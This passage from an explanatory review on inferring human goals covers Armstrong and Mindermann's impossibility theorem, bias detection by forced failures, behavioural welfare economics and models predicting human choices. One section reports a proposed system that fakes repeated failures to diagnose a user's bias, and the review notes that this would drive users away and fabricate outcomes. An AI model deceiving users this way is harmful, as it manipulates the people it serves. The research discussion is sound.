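| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Takes the ring road |
| Creature of habit | Any number | Any number | Takes the bridge regardless | Depends on the numbers |

All of them predict the bridge every morning, so another ten years of mornings would not favour any of them. A system that settles on the maximiser copies the driver and finds no mistakes. One that settles on the minimiser treats the driver's choice as a mistake every day and takes the ring road instead. If the system settles on habit, its route depends on which reward function it happened to pair with the habit. A function that assigns zero to both routes gives no basis for choosing between them, while one that assigns a higher number to the ring road leads the system to take the ring road.

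Few people would believe in the minimiser, but a commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's two authors, gives more realistic cases. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want the coffee, or may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it. The same person has never tried heroin. A system could infer that they don't want it, or that abstaining is a mistake, because anyone who tries heroin then acts as if they want it. In each case, the two explanations combine different goals with different models of irrationality but predict the same behaviour.

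A system that guesses wrong about what the driver wants can have high regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the system's policy earns. Suppose the system takes the bridge, and the driver's true rewards are −1 for the bridge and 1 for the ring road. Its regret is then 2, the maximum possible. Its regret is also 2 if it takes the ring road and the rewards are reversed. The safest option is to flip a coin, which has an expected regret of at most 1 whatever the driver wants.

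In 2017, Everitt and colleagues proved that if a system sees its rewards through an arbitrarily corrupted signal, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to human behaviour by treating the unknown planner as the corruption. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought there was little new in this step and called the work on simplicity the main contribution. The bound describes only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every attempt to infer a goal turns out this badly.

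### What more observation can settle

Researchers in IRL already knew that behaviour doesn't single out one reward function, even when the person is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a classification of this ambiguity from a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh. Part of it is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. The rest shrinks as the learner watches the person in more environments.

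Suppose the bridge saves ten minutes and charges a toll, and the driver is perfectly rational. If the driver pays a £2 toll, ten minutes must be worth at least £2 to them. If they still pay at £3 but switch to the ring road at £4, ten minutes are worth between £3 and £4 to them. Trying tolls between those two prices would narrow the range further.

The driver may not be rational. A driver who wants to lose as much time and money as possible, but always picks the route that serves this wish worst, would make exactly the same choice as the rational driver at every toll. A new price therefore narrows the range for both equally and never rules out either. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann call the ambiguity about planners worse than the ordinary kind. Their learner has the person's choice at every possible toll from the start, and even that isn't enough to distinguish the two drivers.

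Economists who estimate preferences from choices meet the ordinary ambiguity too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns. With |S| situations and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| rewards to find. But the choice probabilities in each situation must sum to 1, so behaviour supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers. For ten situations and three actions, that makes 30 unknown rewards and 20 numbers to find them with. One extra restriction on the rewards in each situation makes up the difference. Without such restrictions, the rewards can change while the behaviour stays the same:

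R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V gives each situation a number, s′ is the situation that comes next, and γ is how much the person values the next step relative to this one. Under R′ the person collects a bonus on entering a situation and hands it back on leaving, so no plan comes out ahead of where it was.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a person by their rewards, beliefs and patience. Behaviour alone doesn't determine all three, so researchers have to assume some of them to learn the others. In one of the paper's examples, they assume that a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and can then infer the player's beliefs from their choices.

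An algorithm can infer more about a person's goals if it assumes more about how they choose actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning a task. One assumption it considers is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall against the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero. From this, the algorithm can generally infer only the person's preferred action in each situation, not how they rank the others. Under the stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality, the algorithm's error about the whole reward function has a guaranteed limit, which depends on how often the person visited each situation.

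### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists constantly face rival theories that fit the same data, and simplicity is how they usually choose. Armstrong and Mindermann give a formula that shows where this preference would enter:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

summed over all planners p. The probability of someone's behaviour, given their goal, depends on how probable each planner was beforehand. Without the last term the formula has no value. A simplicity prior fills the term in by making planners with short descriptions more probable, which seems a modest thing to assume.

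Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A very short program can output a row of a million sevens, but a program that outputs the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list of results.

These lengths depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner and the correct reward function. Choosing the shortest program would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which a few basic operations need little code. These include applying a planner to a reward function, putting a minus sign in front of both, and turning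 a policy into a planner that always returns it. Let c be the most that the combinations of these operations used in the proof can add to a program's length.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever that may be. Take its program and add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The result is a program for the policy π. Now wrap π up again in any of the following ways:

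- the planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere;
- the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- the planner takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

Each wrapping adds at most c to the length, so each of these pairs is at most c longer than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts from habit, another describes a person who wants only to do exactly what they do, and a third describes a person who wants above all to avoid doing what they do and always fails.

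A similar argument covers reversed goals. Define the planner −p so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if the true pair is (p, R), the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour from the opposite goals, and its length is within c of the true pair's.

These results are proofs, given a reasonable language, but they establish less than the paper's title suggests. They place the degenerate pairs within c of the simplest pair, but even a small gap can matter, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. If a wrapping adds ten bits, the simplest pair is about a thousand times as probable as the wrapped one. The true pair could therefore still be the simplest, and a simplicity prior would then favour it over the degenerate ones. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need the further claim that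 any explanation people would recognise as reasonable is well above the minimum length. They state this as a conjecture and argue for it informally, since a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem.

### Is the true explanation more complex?

Part of the argument is that human irrationality is intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, where irrelevant numbers sway people's judgements, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner has to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the true planner-reward pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Those pairs have to produce the same intricate behaviour, because the purchases are part of the person's policy.

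Armstrong and Mindermann's better argument is that the true pair contains something the policy lacks. Anyone who had it could calculate, for every situation, how much the person loses by acting as they do and not as well as possible. Call this list the bias table. For the degenerate pairs the table is trivial, with the same number in every row. The true pair has to generate both the policy and a complicated table, so, up to a small constant,

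K(p, R) ≥ K(π, bias table).

If the table needs information that a short program can't extract from the policy, the true pair is longer than the degenerate pairs by about the length of that information.

There is evidence that identifying mistakes requires more than behaviour, because people's judgements of what is rational vary. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. A table of a person's biases would therefore record facts about whoever drew it up, and those facts are not in that person's behaviour.

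The argument has a gap, because nobody knows what the shortest program for a human policy looks like. That depends partly on how brains work, which the mathematics doesn't settle. If the brain contains something like a store of goals and a flawed procedure that acts on them, the shortest way to predict a person may be to run those two parts. The bias table would then add almost nothing to the program's length, and the degenerate pairs would be longer. If Christiano is right that decisions come out of a mess of interacting processes, there may be no such parts to find, and the conjecture looks much stronger.

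Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched without success for a simple method of separating goals from errors. This is weak evidence, because a simple method can still be hard to find, as the history of physics shows.

The NeurIPS reviewer who doubted the novelty of the regret bound also raised this weak point, objecting that the submitted draft simply assumed the bias table was complex even for someone who knew the policy. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

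If the conjecture is wrong and the true pair is the simplest, the learner is better off, but it can never check. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a theory on which tiny invisible angels push every particle about exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change the odds between the two theories. This is harmless in physics, since an engineer can build the same satellite with either one. The odds between two accounts of a person's goals can also be impossible to change by observation, but a system that acts on one account may do the opposite of a system that acts on the other.

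### Other ways to measure simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity may be the wrong measure, because it ignores how long a program takes to run, and some of the degenerate pairs look slow. For example, when the reward is for doing whatever π does, a planner searching for the highest-reward action has to compute π's choice once for every available action. A measure that also penalised running time might rank such pairs lower.

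Armstrong and Mindermann tested two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, and the other adds the running time itself. Neither helps against the creature of habit, which runs about as fast as the policy because its planner ignores the reward. The other degenerate pairs also avoid the penalty if the planner can read the reward function's source code, because it can then recognise that the code only checks what π does, run π once, and return the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this second result.

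Penalising the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner fails for a simpler reason. The first penalty favours the creature of habit, whose reward function is zero everywhere, which is as simple as possible. The second favours the maximiser and the minimiser, whose planners are about the simplest there are.

Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would eliminate all three. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that parts of the eliminated pairs can be combined into one that meets this requirement. A simple rule can divide all situations into two groups, with the person modelled as acting out of habit in one and maximising reward in the other. The choice of rule then determines how the complexity is split between the planner and the reward function. They admit that this hybrid may not be the simplest pair that meets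 the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler. They have shown that this particular requirement is easy to get around, but not that every such requirement would be.

### How people seem to manage it

People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Anyone watching a stranger pull at a door marked "push" would say that the stranger wants to go in and has made a mistake. It would be surprising if such inferences were provably impossible.

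The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn by observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

One of their examples illustrates such an assumption. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win a big pot, and think from his manner that he has the winning cards. Either explanation fits her decision, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this game.

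An onlooker could test what Alice wants by showing her Bob's cards. If he holds the winning pair, she folds if she wants the money and pays up if she wants him to have it. But this works only if the onlooker assumes that Alice will play sensibly for whatever she wants, an assumption so natural that people don't notice making it. If she might be trying to win money and getting it backwards, the onlooker can't tell from her paying up which of the two she wants.

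So the ease with which people infer goals doesn't contradict the theorem. It shows that people can hold suitable assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct or that anyone can write them down. People who share a prejudice also agree with each other, and the American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, which suggests that some of the assumptions are specific to a culture. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging other people's rationality to social skill, which feels simple to those who have it but is very hard to turn into code.

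Asking Alice about her goals doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is also behaviour. It is evidence about those goals only if the listener assumes she knows them and is telling the truth.

### A user with a hidden bias

Most of the strange planners in these proofs would never occur to an engineer, so the problem might go away if a system considered only sensible ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a much narrower case. Every user in its model wants good outcomes and learns from experience by the same sensible rule, but only some users perceive their experiences accurately. The system sees only each user's choices and must infer from them whether that user perceives accurately.

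Say the choice is between four restaurants where the chance of a good meal is 20%, 50%, 60% and 35%. The user starts out unsure of these numbers and updates their beliefs after each meal. Before each visit, they imagine a plausible quality for every restaurant, drawn at random from their current beliefs, and go to the one that comes out best. (This is a standard method called Thompson sampling. It mostly picks the favourite and sometimes tries another.)

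A user with a fixed bias registers a good meal as good with probability u and a bad meal as good with probability v. If a restaurant's true chance of a good meal is μ, the user experiences it as

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ).

In one of the simulations, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so the user's chances of recording a good meal at the four restaurants are 27%, 45%, 51% and 36%. A second user, with accurate perception, could live in a town where those are the true chances of a good meal. If both users begin with the same beliefs, their first choices have the same probabilities. At any given restaurant they are equally likely to record a good meal, so their updated beliefs also have the same probabilities, as do their choices on the next visit and every later one. However long the system watches, its guess about which user it is watching will be no better than chance.

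The bias can even reverse the user's ranking. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the same four restaurants feel like 70%, 55%, 50% and 62.5%, and the user comes to favour the worst of them. An observer who doesn't know the restaurants can't tell this user from someone with good judgement in a town with different restaurants.

Armstrong and Mindermann's earlier theorem gives the learner full information about the world, whereas Biechy and colleagues hide the quality of the meals. In their simulations, an observer who could see the true outcomes learned to tell the users apart. Standard classifiers trained on up to 800 choices per user, without the outcomes, stayed at 50% accuracy. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scored between 48.8% and 50.7% on the same kind of record. These tests mostly confirm that the simulation matches the proof, because the simulated users satisfy the proof's assumptions.

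The paper proposes a system that makes an option fail on purpose, several times in a row, and records what the user does next. This exposes confirmation bias, which Biechy and colleagues model as a tendency to perceive a failure as a success. The tendency is stronger when the user is already more confident. After a run of bad meals at a restaurant, for example, a biased user keeps coming back, while an unbiased one goes elsewhere. A biased user can therefore get stuck on an inferior option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

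In a typical simulation, the system forced users to keep choosing an option that it made fail, and about 16 failures in a row were enough to classify them correctly 95% of the time. The paper's formula guarantees this accuracy only after 260 failures. A version that left users free to choose took 27 rounds, and the average unbiased user experienced fewer than ten failures.

The claims for watching and for interfering concern different biases:

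| | Fixed bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | Proved impossible | Not known |
| Forcing failures | No help if the user always notices failures; otherwise not fully worked out | Proved possible if the user is already confident enough |

If v is zero, the user with the fixed bias never mistakes a bad meal for a good one. They record each forced failure just as an unbiased user would, so the test can't distinguish the two. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that the paper therefore contains no single bias that watching provably cannot identify but forced failures provably can.

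Biechy and colleagues have little evidence about real decision-makers, since no people took part. When Qwen3-4B classified users as biased or unbiased from a log of choices and forced failures, it was right at most 68% of the time. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best ranked a random biased user above a random unbiased one 92% of the time. When the same model played a user and there was reason to expect success, it reported a success after up to 35% of failures. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

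Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the system can interfere, because it already assumes full information about what the user would do after any number of bad meals. The test succeeds because Biechy and colleagues allow for only two kinds of user, both of whom go to restaurants for good food. A regular who is fond of the waiter would also keep coming back after sixteen bad dinners, and the system would attribute this to bias.

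## What makes a choice a mistake rather than a preference?

Evidence from outside a person's behaviour might show which of their choices were mistakes. But for some choices, there may be no fact about whether they were mistakes or preferences. If a learner classified those choices anyway, its classification would only reflect its designers' assumptions.

Economists have the same problem. They traditionally judged people's welfare by their choices, assuming that people choose what is best for them. Psychologists then found that choices shift with the wording of a question or the layout of a shop. Behavioural welfare economics is the attempt to judge what is good for people whose choices shift in this way.

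### Three choices and four standards

A chess player leaves their queen where a bishop can take it. A student starts an essay the day before it is due, expecting it to take one day, and misses the deadline because it takes three. A dieter who has resolved to eat fruit buys a slice of cream cake.

The chess move is the easiest to judge because the rules fix the goal. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give an everyday equivalent. Competing energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. Hardly anyone would object to calling this a mistake, since the ranking by price doesn't depend on what the customer thinks. Cake and fruit have no such ranking. (Even in chess, the rules only fix what counts as winning. A parent who gives away the queen so that a child can win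 hasn't blundered.)

One standard calls a choice a mistake if it rested on a false belief about the options or their consequences, as when a chess player loses a queen they thought was safe, or a student misses a deadline because they thought the essay would take a day. But a student who gives themselves an 80% chance of finishing on time should expect to miss one deadline in five, so a single late essay could just be bad luck. The standard also doesn't cover a dieter who eats cake knowing what is in it.

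Another standard is whether the choice works against the person's own stated aim. Eating cake is a mistake by this standard if a dieter wants to lose weight, but the dieter may also say that life's small pleasures matter. A third standard is whether the person regrets the choice on reflection, which depends on when they reflect.

The last standard is whether a choice reverses when an irrelevant feature of the situation changes. If the dieter takes whichever dessert is at the front of the counter, something seems to have gone wrong, but it isn't clear which choice was the error. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students valued a coffee mug at $7.12 when selling it and $3.12 when choosing between it and money. The gap looks irrational because both groups could leave with the same things, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. This standard also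 misses consistent errors, such as those of a beginner who loses the queen every time because they have forgotten how bishops move.

| Standard | Chess blunder | Missed deadline | Dieter's cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Mistake | Mistake, if the estimate was unreasonable | No mistake |
| Failure by a stated aim | Mistake, unless the player wanted to lose | Mistake, if the student aimed to be on time | Depends on which aim |
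| Regret on reflection | Mistake, if the player wanted to win | Mistake, unless the late start was worth it | Depends on when the dieter reflects |
| Reversal | Only if the player would sometimes see the danger | Only if something irrelevant changed the starting date | An inconsistency, but no verdict on the cake |

### Excluding choices made under suspect conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2009, try to judge welfare from choices without guessing at the goals behind them. They describe each choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature that may sway the choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. The position of the cake on the counter is an example. They then write

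x P* y

if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose the counter also has a stale biscuit, which the dieter never takes when cake or fruit is available. Then cake P* biscuit and fruit P* biscuit. If the dieter's choice between cake and fruit depends on where they are on the counter, P* doesn't rank those two, and the planner must accept the ambiguity. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never contains a cycle, even when the underlying choices do.

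To reduce the ambiguity, they exclude "suspect" situations, in which the person misperceives the options, for example because they weren't paying attention, forgot something relevant, or wrongly predicted the consequences. A choice is then a mistake if it was made in a suspect situation and the person's choices in other situations contradict it. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, though the traffic comes from the right. These pedestrians' choices when they notice the traffic are a better guide to what they want.

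This works well for two of the three cases. The player would move the queen if someone pointed out the bishop, and the student would start earlier if they knew how long the essay would take. Calling the dieter's choice a mistake would require evidence that the display case interferes with how the dieter perceives the options. Bernheim and Rangel had earlier made such an argument about addictive drugs, citing neuroscience that repeated use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward in response to drug-related cues.

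The method can't decide between a person's choices at different times. Suppose the dieter orders fruit when choosing a day ahead but takes cake at the counter. The earlier choice may be the better guide because it was free of temptation, or the later one may be better because people only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is in front of them. Letting the dieter decide which choice should count doesn't help, because that decision would also have to be made in advance, away from the cake.

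Bernheim and Rangel must therefore judge which features of a situation are irrelevant and what makes a situation suspect, since choices don't settle either question. They count hunger as relevant to welfare, for instance, so a hungry dieter who wants cake and a full one who doesn't aren't contradicting each other. *How Are Preferences Revealed* lists five conditions under which people's choices are more likely to depart from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices with consequences spread over time. An analyst who treated all five as suspect would have to exclude nearly every decision about food.

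### Revealing mistakes with bets

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, infer a person's beliefs from their bets, compare those beliefs with the facts, and then use any error to interpret the person's other choices.

Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times. A person can bet on heads, which gives a 55% chance of winning $1 if heads comes up, or on tails, which gives a 45% chance of winning $1 if tails comes up. If p is the person's probability for tails, betting on tails makes sense only when

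0.45p > 0.55(1 − p),

which means p > 0.55. Someone who bets on tails has revealed a belief in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due". The bet wins 22.5% of the time, whereas heads would have won 27.5%.

The error then helps to reveal what the person likes. For example, they might want blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads after six heads, and the reverse after six tails. Both arrangements actually give an even chance of each berry, so if the person's beliefs were correct, a taste for one berry couldn't explain the pattern. An observer who knows about the fallacy can tell that the person prefers blueberries and is attaching them to the outcome they think more likely. As Kőszegi and Rabin put it, preferences can be "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior".

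The inference assumes that the person values money equally whichever way the coin lands. That assumption is reasonable for a coin flip but doubtful for the stock market, because an investor would be poorer after a crash and might value an extra dollar more. Their bets would then reflect how much they would need the money in a crash, as well as how likely they think a crash is.

Bets can also test people's predictions about themselves. The student could name a day and receive a small payment for handing in the essay on that day. If they always name Friday and always finish on Monday, their prediction is wrong, provided the payment is too small to affect when they finish. But if they sometimes finish on Friday, they may be naming Friday to give themselves a reason to work. Kőszegi and Rabin say they haven't found a way to measure beliefs in such cases.

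A dieter who orders cake while hungry, for a time when they will be full, may be making a false prediction after all, like the student. In a 1998 field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Kőszegi and Rabin would suspect projection bias, in which people underestimate how much their tastes will change when their condition does.

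To work out which snack would be best, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people understand the value of food to someone in their current condition. They also assume that some other good, such as retirement savings, is worth the same to a hungry person as to a full one, which lets them compare how much a snack matters in each condition. Choices alone don't establish either assumption.

Even when behaviour clearly reveals a mistake, it may not show what the person's goal is. Suppose a pregnant woman wants to give birth without anaesthetic and wrongly predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her goal if she hadn't appreciated how bad the pain would be, but her earlier choice is the better guide if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan she still endorsed. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that researchers can look for other behaviour that distinguishes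 these two explanations, as they would with any rival theories.

Assumptions of this kind are necessary even for people who never make mistakes. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), by the same two economists, describes a rational person who would be happier with no sweets in the house but never has them removed, because that would mean admitting weakness. Someone who isn't tempted by sweets could make the same choices. In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), Koszegi and Rabin conclude that choices alone never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data.

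### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues think much of behavioural welfare economics starts from a mistaken assumption. They call its usual method "preference purification". An economist removes the effects of limited attention, information, intelligence and self-control from a person's choices, and treats what remains as the person's real preferences. In their view, this assumes that a person is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell, though psychologists have found evidence only of the biases and not of such an agent.

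They illustrate the objection with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. Imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do, but suppose this doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the item at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. His choices therefore also change with the display, so removing Joe's errors doesn't uncover a stable preference.

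The thought experiment shows that a choice can depend on irrelevant features without containing an error. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it gives no reason to doubt that the chess blunder and the choice of the expensive energy tariff are mistakes. The criticism also applies less to Bernheim and Rangel than to most, because they never claim that every pair of options has a ranking. If SuperReasoner's choices conflict, P* doesn't rank cake against fruit. Thoma (2020) argues that their framework can survive the criticism if its foundations are rethought.

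The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied with a version of the regret standard. If Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Seeing this doesn't require an inner agent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *'On the Econ within'* by describing a Joe who also values small pleasures and spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Which of these is the real Joe may have a different answer at the mirror than in the cafeteria.

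This answers Hausman only by changing the example. The regret standard would give a stable answer for someone who regretted cake both when looking in the mirror and when standing at the counter, and who never regretted fruit. How many dieters are like this is an empirical question that neither side's argument answers.

People sometimes treat their own choices as errors. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, subjects had an incentive to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those principles. Many revised their choices to fit. Decades earlier, the statistician Leonard Savage changed one of his answers to the Allais paradox after noticing that they broke his own axioms. Infante and colleagues point out that he could have removed the inconsistency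 by changing either answer, and that nothing shows the one he changed was wrong.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences don't require a perfect reasoner inside the person. But Joe could become coherent by always preferring cake or by always preferring fruit, so coherence alone doesn't determine which preference to attribute to him. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's later criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by people's opportunities, also has limitations.

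### Assumptions about what counts

Each of the four standards is what Armstrong calls a normative assumption. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* mentions two that an engineer could build into a system: that regret is bad, and that lying about one's values resembles lying about facts. Assumptions like these can rule out the perverse planners in the impossibility theorem. They don't all support the same explanation of the dieter's behaviour, though, and "regret is bad" doesn't settle whether to listen to the dieter at the mirror or at the counter.

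Armstrong later proposed a way to combine such conflicting evidence. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a system would collect "partial preferences", which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, each tied to how the person was picturing the situation at the time. It would then combine them, starting with the person's views about how to settle conflicts among their other preferences. The post's objection is that people often endorse higher-level principles that would be disastrous if an AI system acted on them. Bernheim and Rangel's point about choices between choices also applies here, since a view about which preferences should win is itself a preference formed in a particular situation.

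Christiano suspected that the question of what people really want isn't well defined, and Joe's case shows what that might look like. A complete theory of attention could predict every dessert he takes without marking any of them as an error. That possibility goes further than the impossibility theorem, which allows for a fact about what people want that their behaviour doesn't determine. But the same theory would also show that the chess player never noticed the bishop, and together with the player's wish to win, that is enough to call the move a mistake. So the question may be well defined for some choices even if it isn't for others.

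### Improving only the clear cases

A learner can outperform its demonstrator without classifying every choice as a mistake or a preference. Suppose a household assistant learns from someone who pays £15 a month too much for identical energy and eats cake on 3 days in 10. The assistant could switch the tariff and leave the desserts alone, which would save the person £15 a month whether or not eating the cake is a mistake.

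The same approach works when only part of a ranking is clear. Score each dessert as pleasure + w × health, where w is how much health counts and ranges from 0 to 1 depending on where someone asks the dieter:

| Dessert | Pleasure | Health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Fruit | 4 | 6 | 4 + 6w |
| Stale biscuit | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The biscuit is worse than both alternatives at every value of w, so the assistant can safely stop buying it. Fruit is better than cake only when w is above two-thirds. If the assistant overrides the person only when the change is better at every acceptable value of w, it will never make them worse off by any of those values. It will also leave many choices alone, especially in decisions such as designing a city, where most plans are better in some respects and worse in others.

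*Future directions for ambitious value learning* warns that a system that handles uncertainty by maximising the average of several possible goals ends up pursuing a single goal again. If the average w is 0.5, fruit scores 7 and the assistant always buys cake. If it is 0.7, fruit scores 8.2 and the assistant always buys fruit, even though the person may not always choose the same one.

Sometimes the assistant has to choose because the shop is about to close. A commenter on Christiano's post suggests that when a preference is unclear, a system should protect the person's ability to decide for themselves, even if that leaves them less satisfied. Here, the assistant might buy both. Infante and colleagues would also accept what they call regularisation, in which a professional adopts a tidy version of a client's preferences so as to act on them. They compare this to an economist who has to record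 a single home address for someone with two. The assistant could settle on a value of w in the same way, as long as nobody mistook that value for a fact about the dieter.

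## How accurately can human decisions be predicted today?

In Christiano's easy goal inference problem, the learner knows what a person would do in every situation. Real systems fall far short of that, but they have improved quickly. Models trained on large records of behaviour predict people's gambles, chess moves and answers in psychology experiments, often better than psychologists' hand-written theories. Any model of mistakes must at least fit how people behave, so these results show what a system can start from when it tries to separate errors from goals.

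Researchers use several measures of how well a model predicts human decisions. Accuracy is the share of choices that the model's top guess gets right. For predictions of what fraction of people will pick each option, researchers often report the share of variance explained, which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for always guessing the average. Work on language models mostly uses the average negative log-likelihood per choice, which is the log loss that cloning minimises. A loss of L means that the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of e^(−L). Lower is better, and a model that always gives two options equal probability has a loss of 0.69.

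### Choices between gambles

Many people would take a certain $4 over a 50% chance of $10, even though the gamble pays $5 on average. According to prospect theory, the best-known account of such choices, people judge outcomes as gains and losses, feel losses more strongly, and give small probabilities too much weight.

In a 2015 competition, entrants received the choice probabilities for 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict them for other pairs. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) points out that 90 pairs is very little data for a problem with so many features. Researchers therefore collected a far larger dataset, called choices13k. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes how they used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to put 13,006 problems to an average of 16 people each.

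Peterson and colleagues used it in a 2021 paper in *Science*. They started with neural networks that could only learn the best-fitting curves for a classical theory, then removed the constraints step by step to see how much the predictions improved. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Peterson's team found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, although the network also rediscovered prospect theory's S-shaped curve for the value of money. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes the resulting theory as a mixture of older ones, in which people's strategy depends on features of the gamble such as its best and worst outcomes.

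Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used language models to classify the reasons people gave for risky choices. They found that the reasons varied more with the structure of the problem than from person to person. In 95% of cases, the classified reasons implied the choice the person had made. This figure doesn't measure how accurately choices can be forecast, because a person's explanation can reveal the choice.

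An ordinary neural network explains 73.8% of the variance in the full choices13k dataset, compared with 45.6% for prospect theory, according to *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024). In *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), a network's squared error on 1,000 unseen problems averaged about 0.014, so its predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. For example, if 60% of people chose one option, the network might have predicted 48% or 72%. Some of this error is unavoidable because each observed percentage comes from a small group of people.

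A short formula can do as well as some of the networks. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports a discovered formula, in the style of prospect theory, that identified the preferred gamble 82.4% of the time, against 82.33% for Peterson's neural version of prospect theory. (That network was one of the constrained ones, so the result doesn't show that the formula matches the best network.)

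Some of what these models learn may be participants' carelessness. When one gamble in choices13k was clearly better than the other, people's choices were surprisingly close to an even split. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* attributes this to extra noise in the online data. A network trained on laboratory choices, with noise of this kind added, predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't been trained on them.

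### One model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one model that could predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each person's session as text giving the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next.

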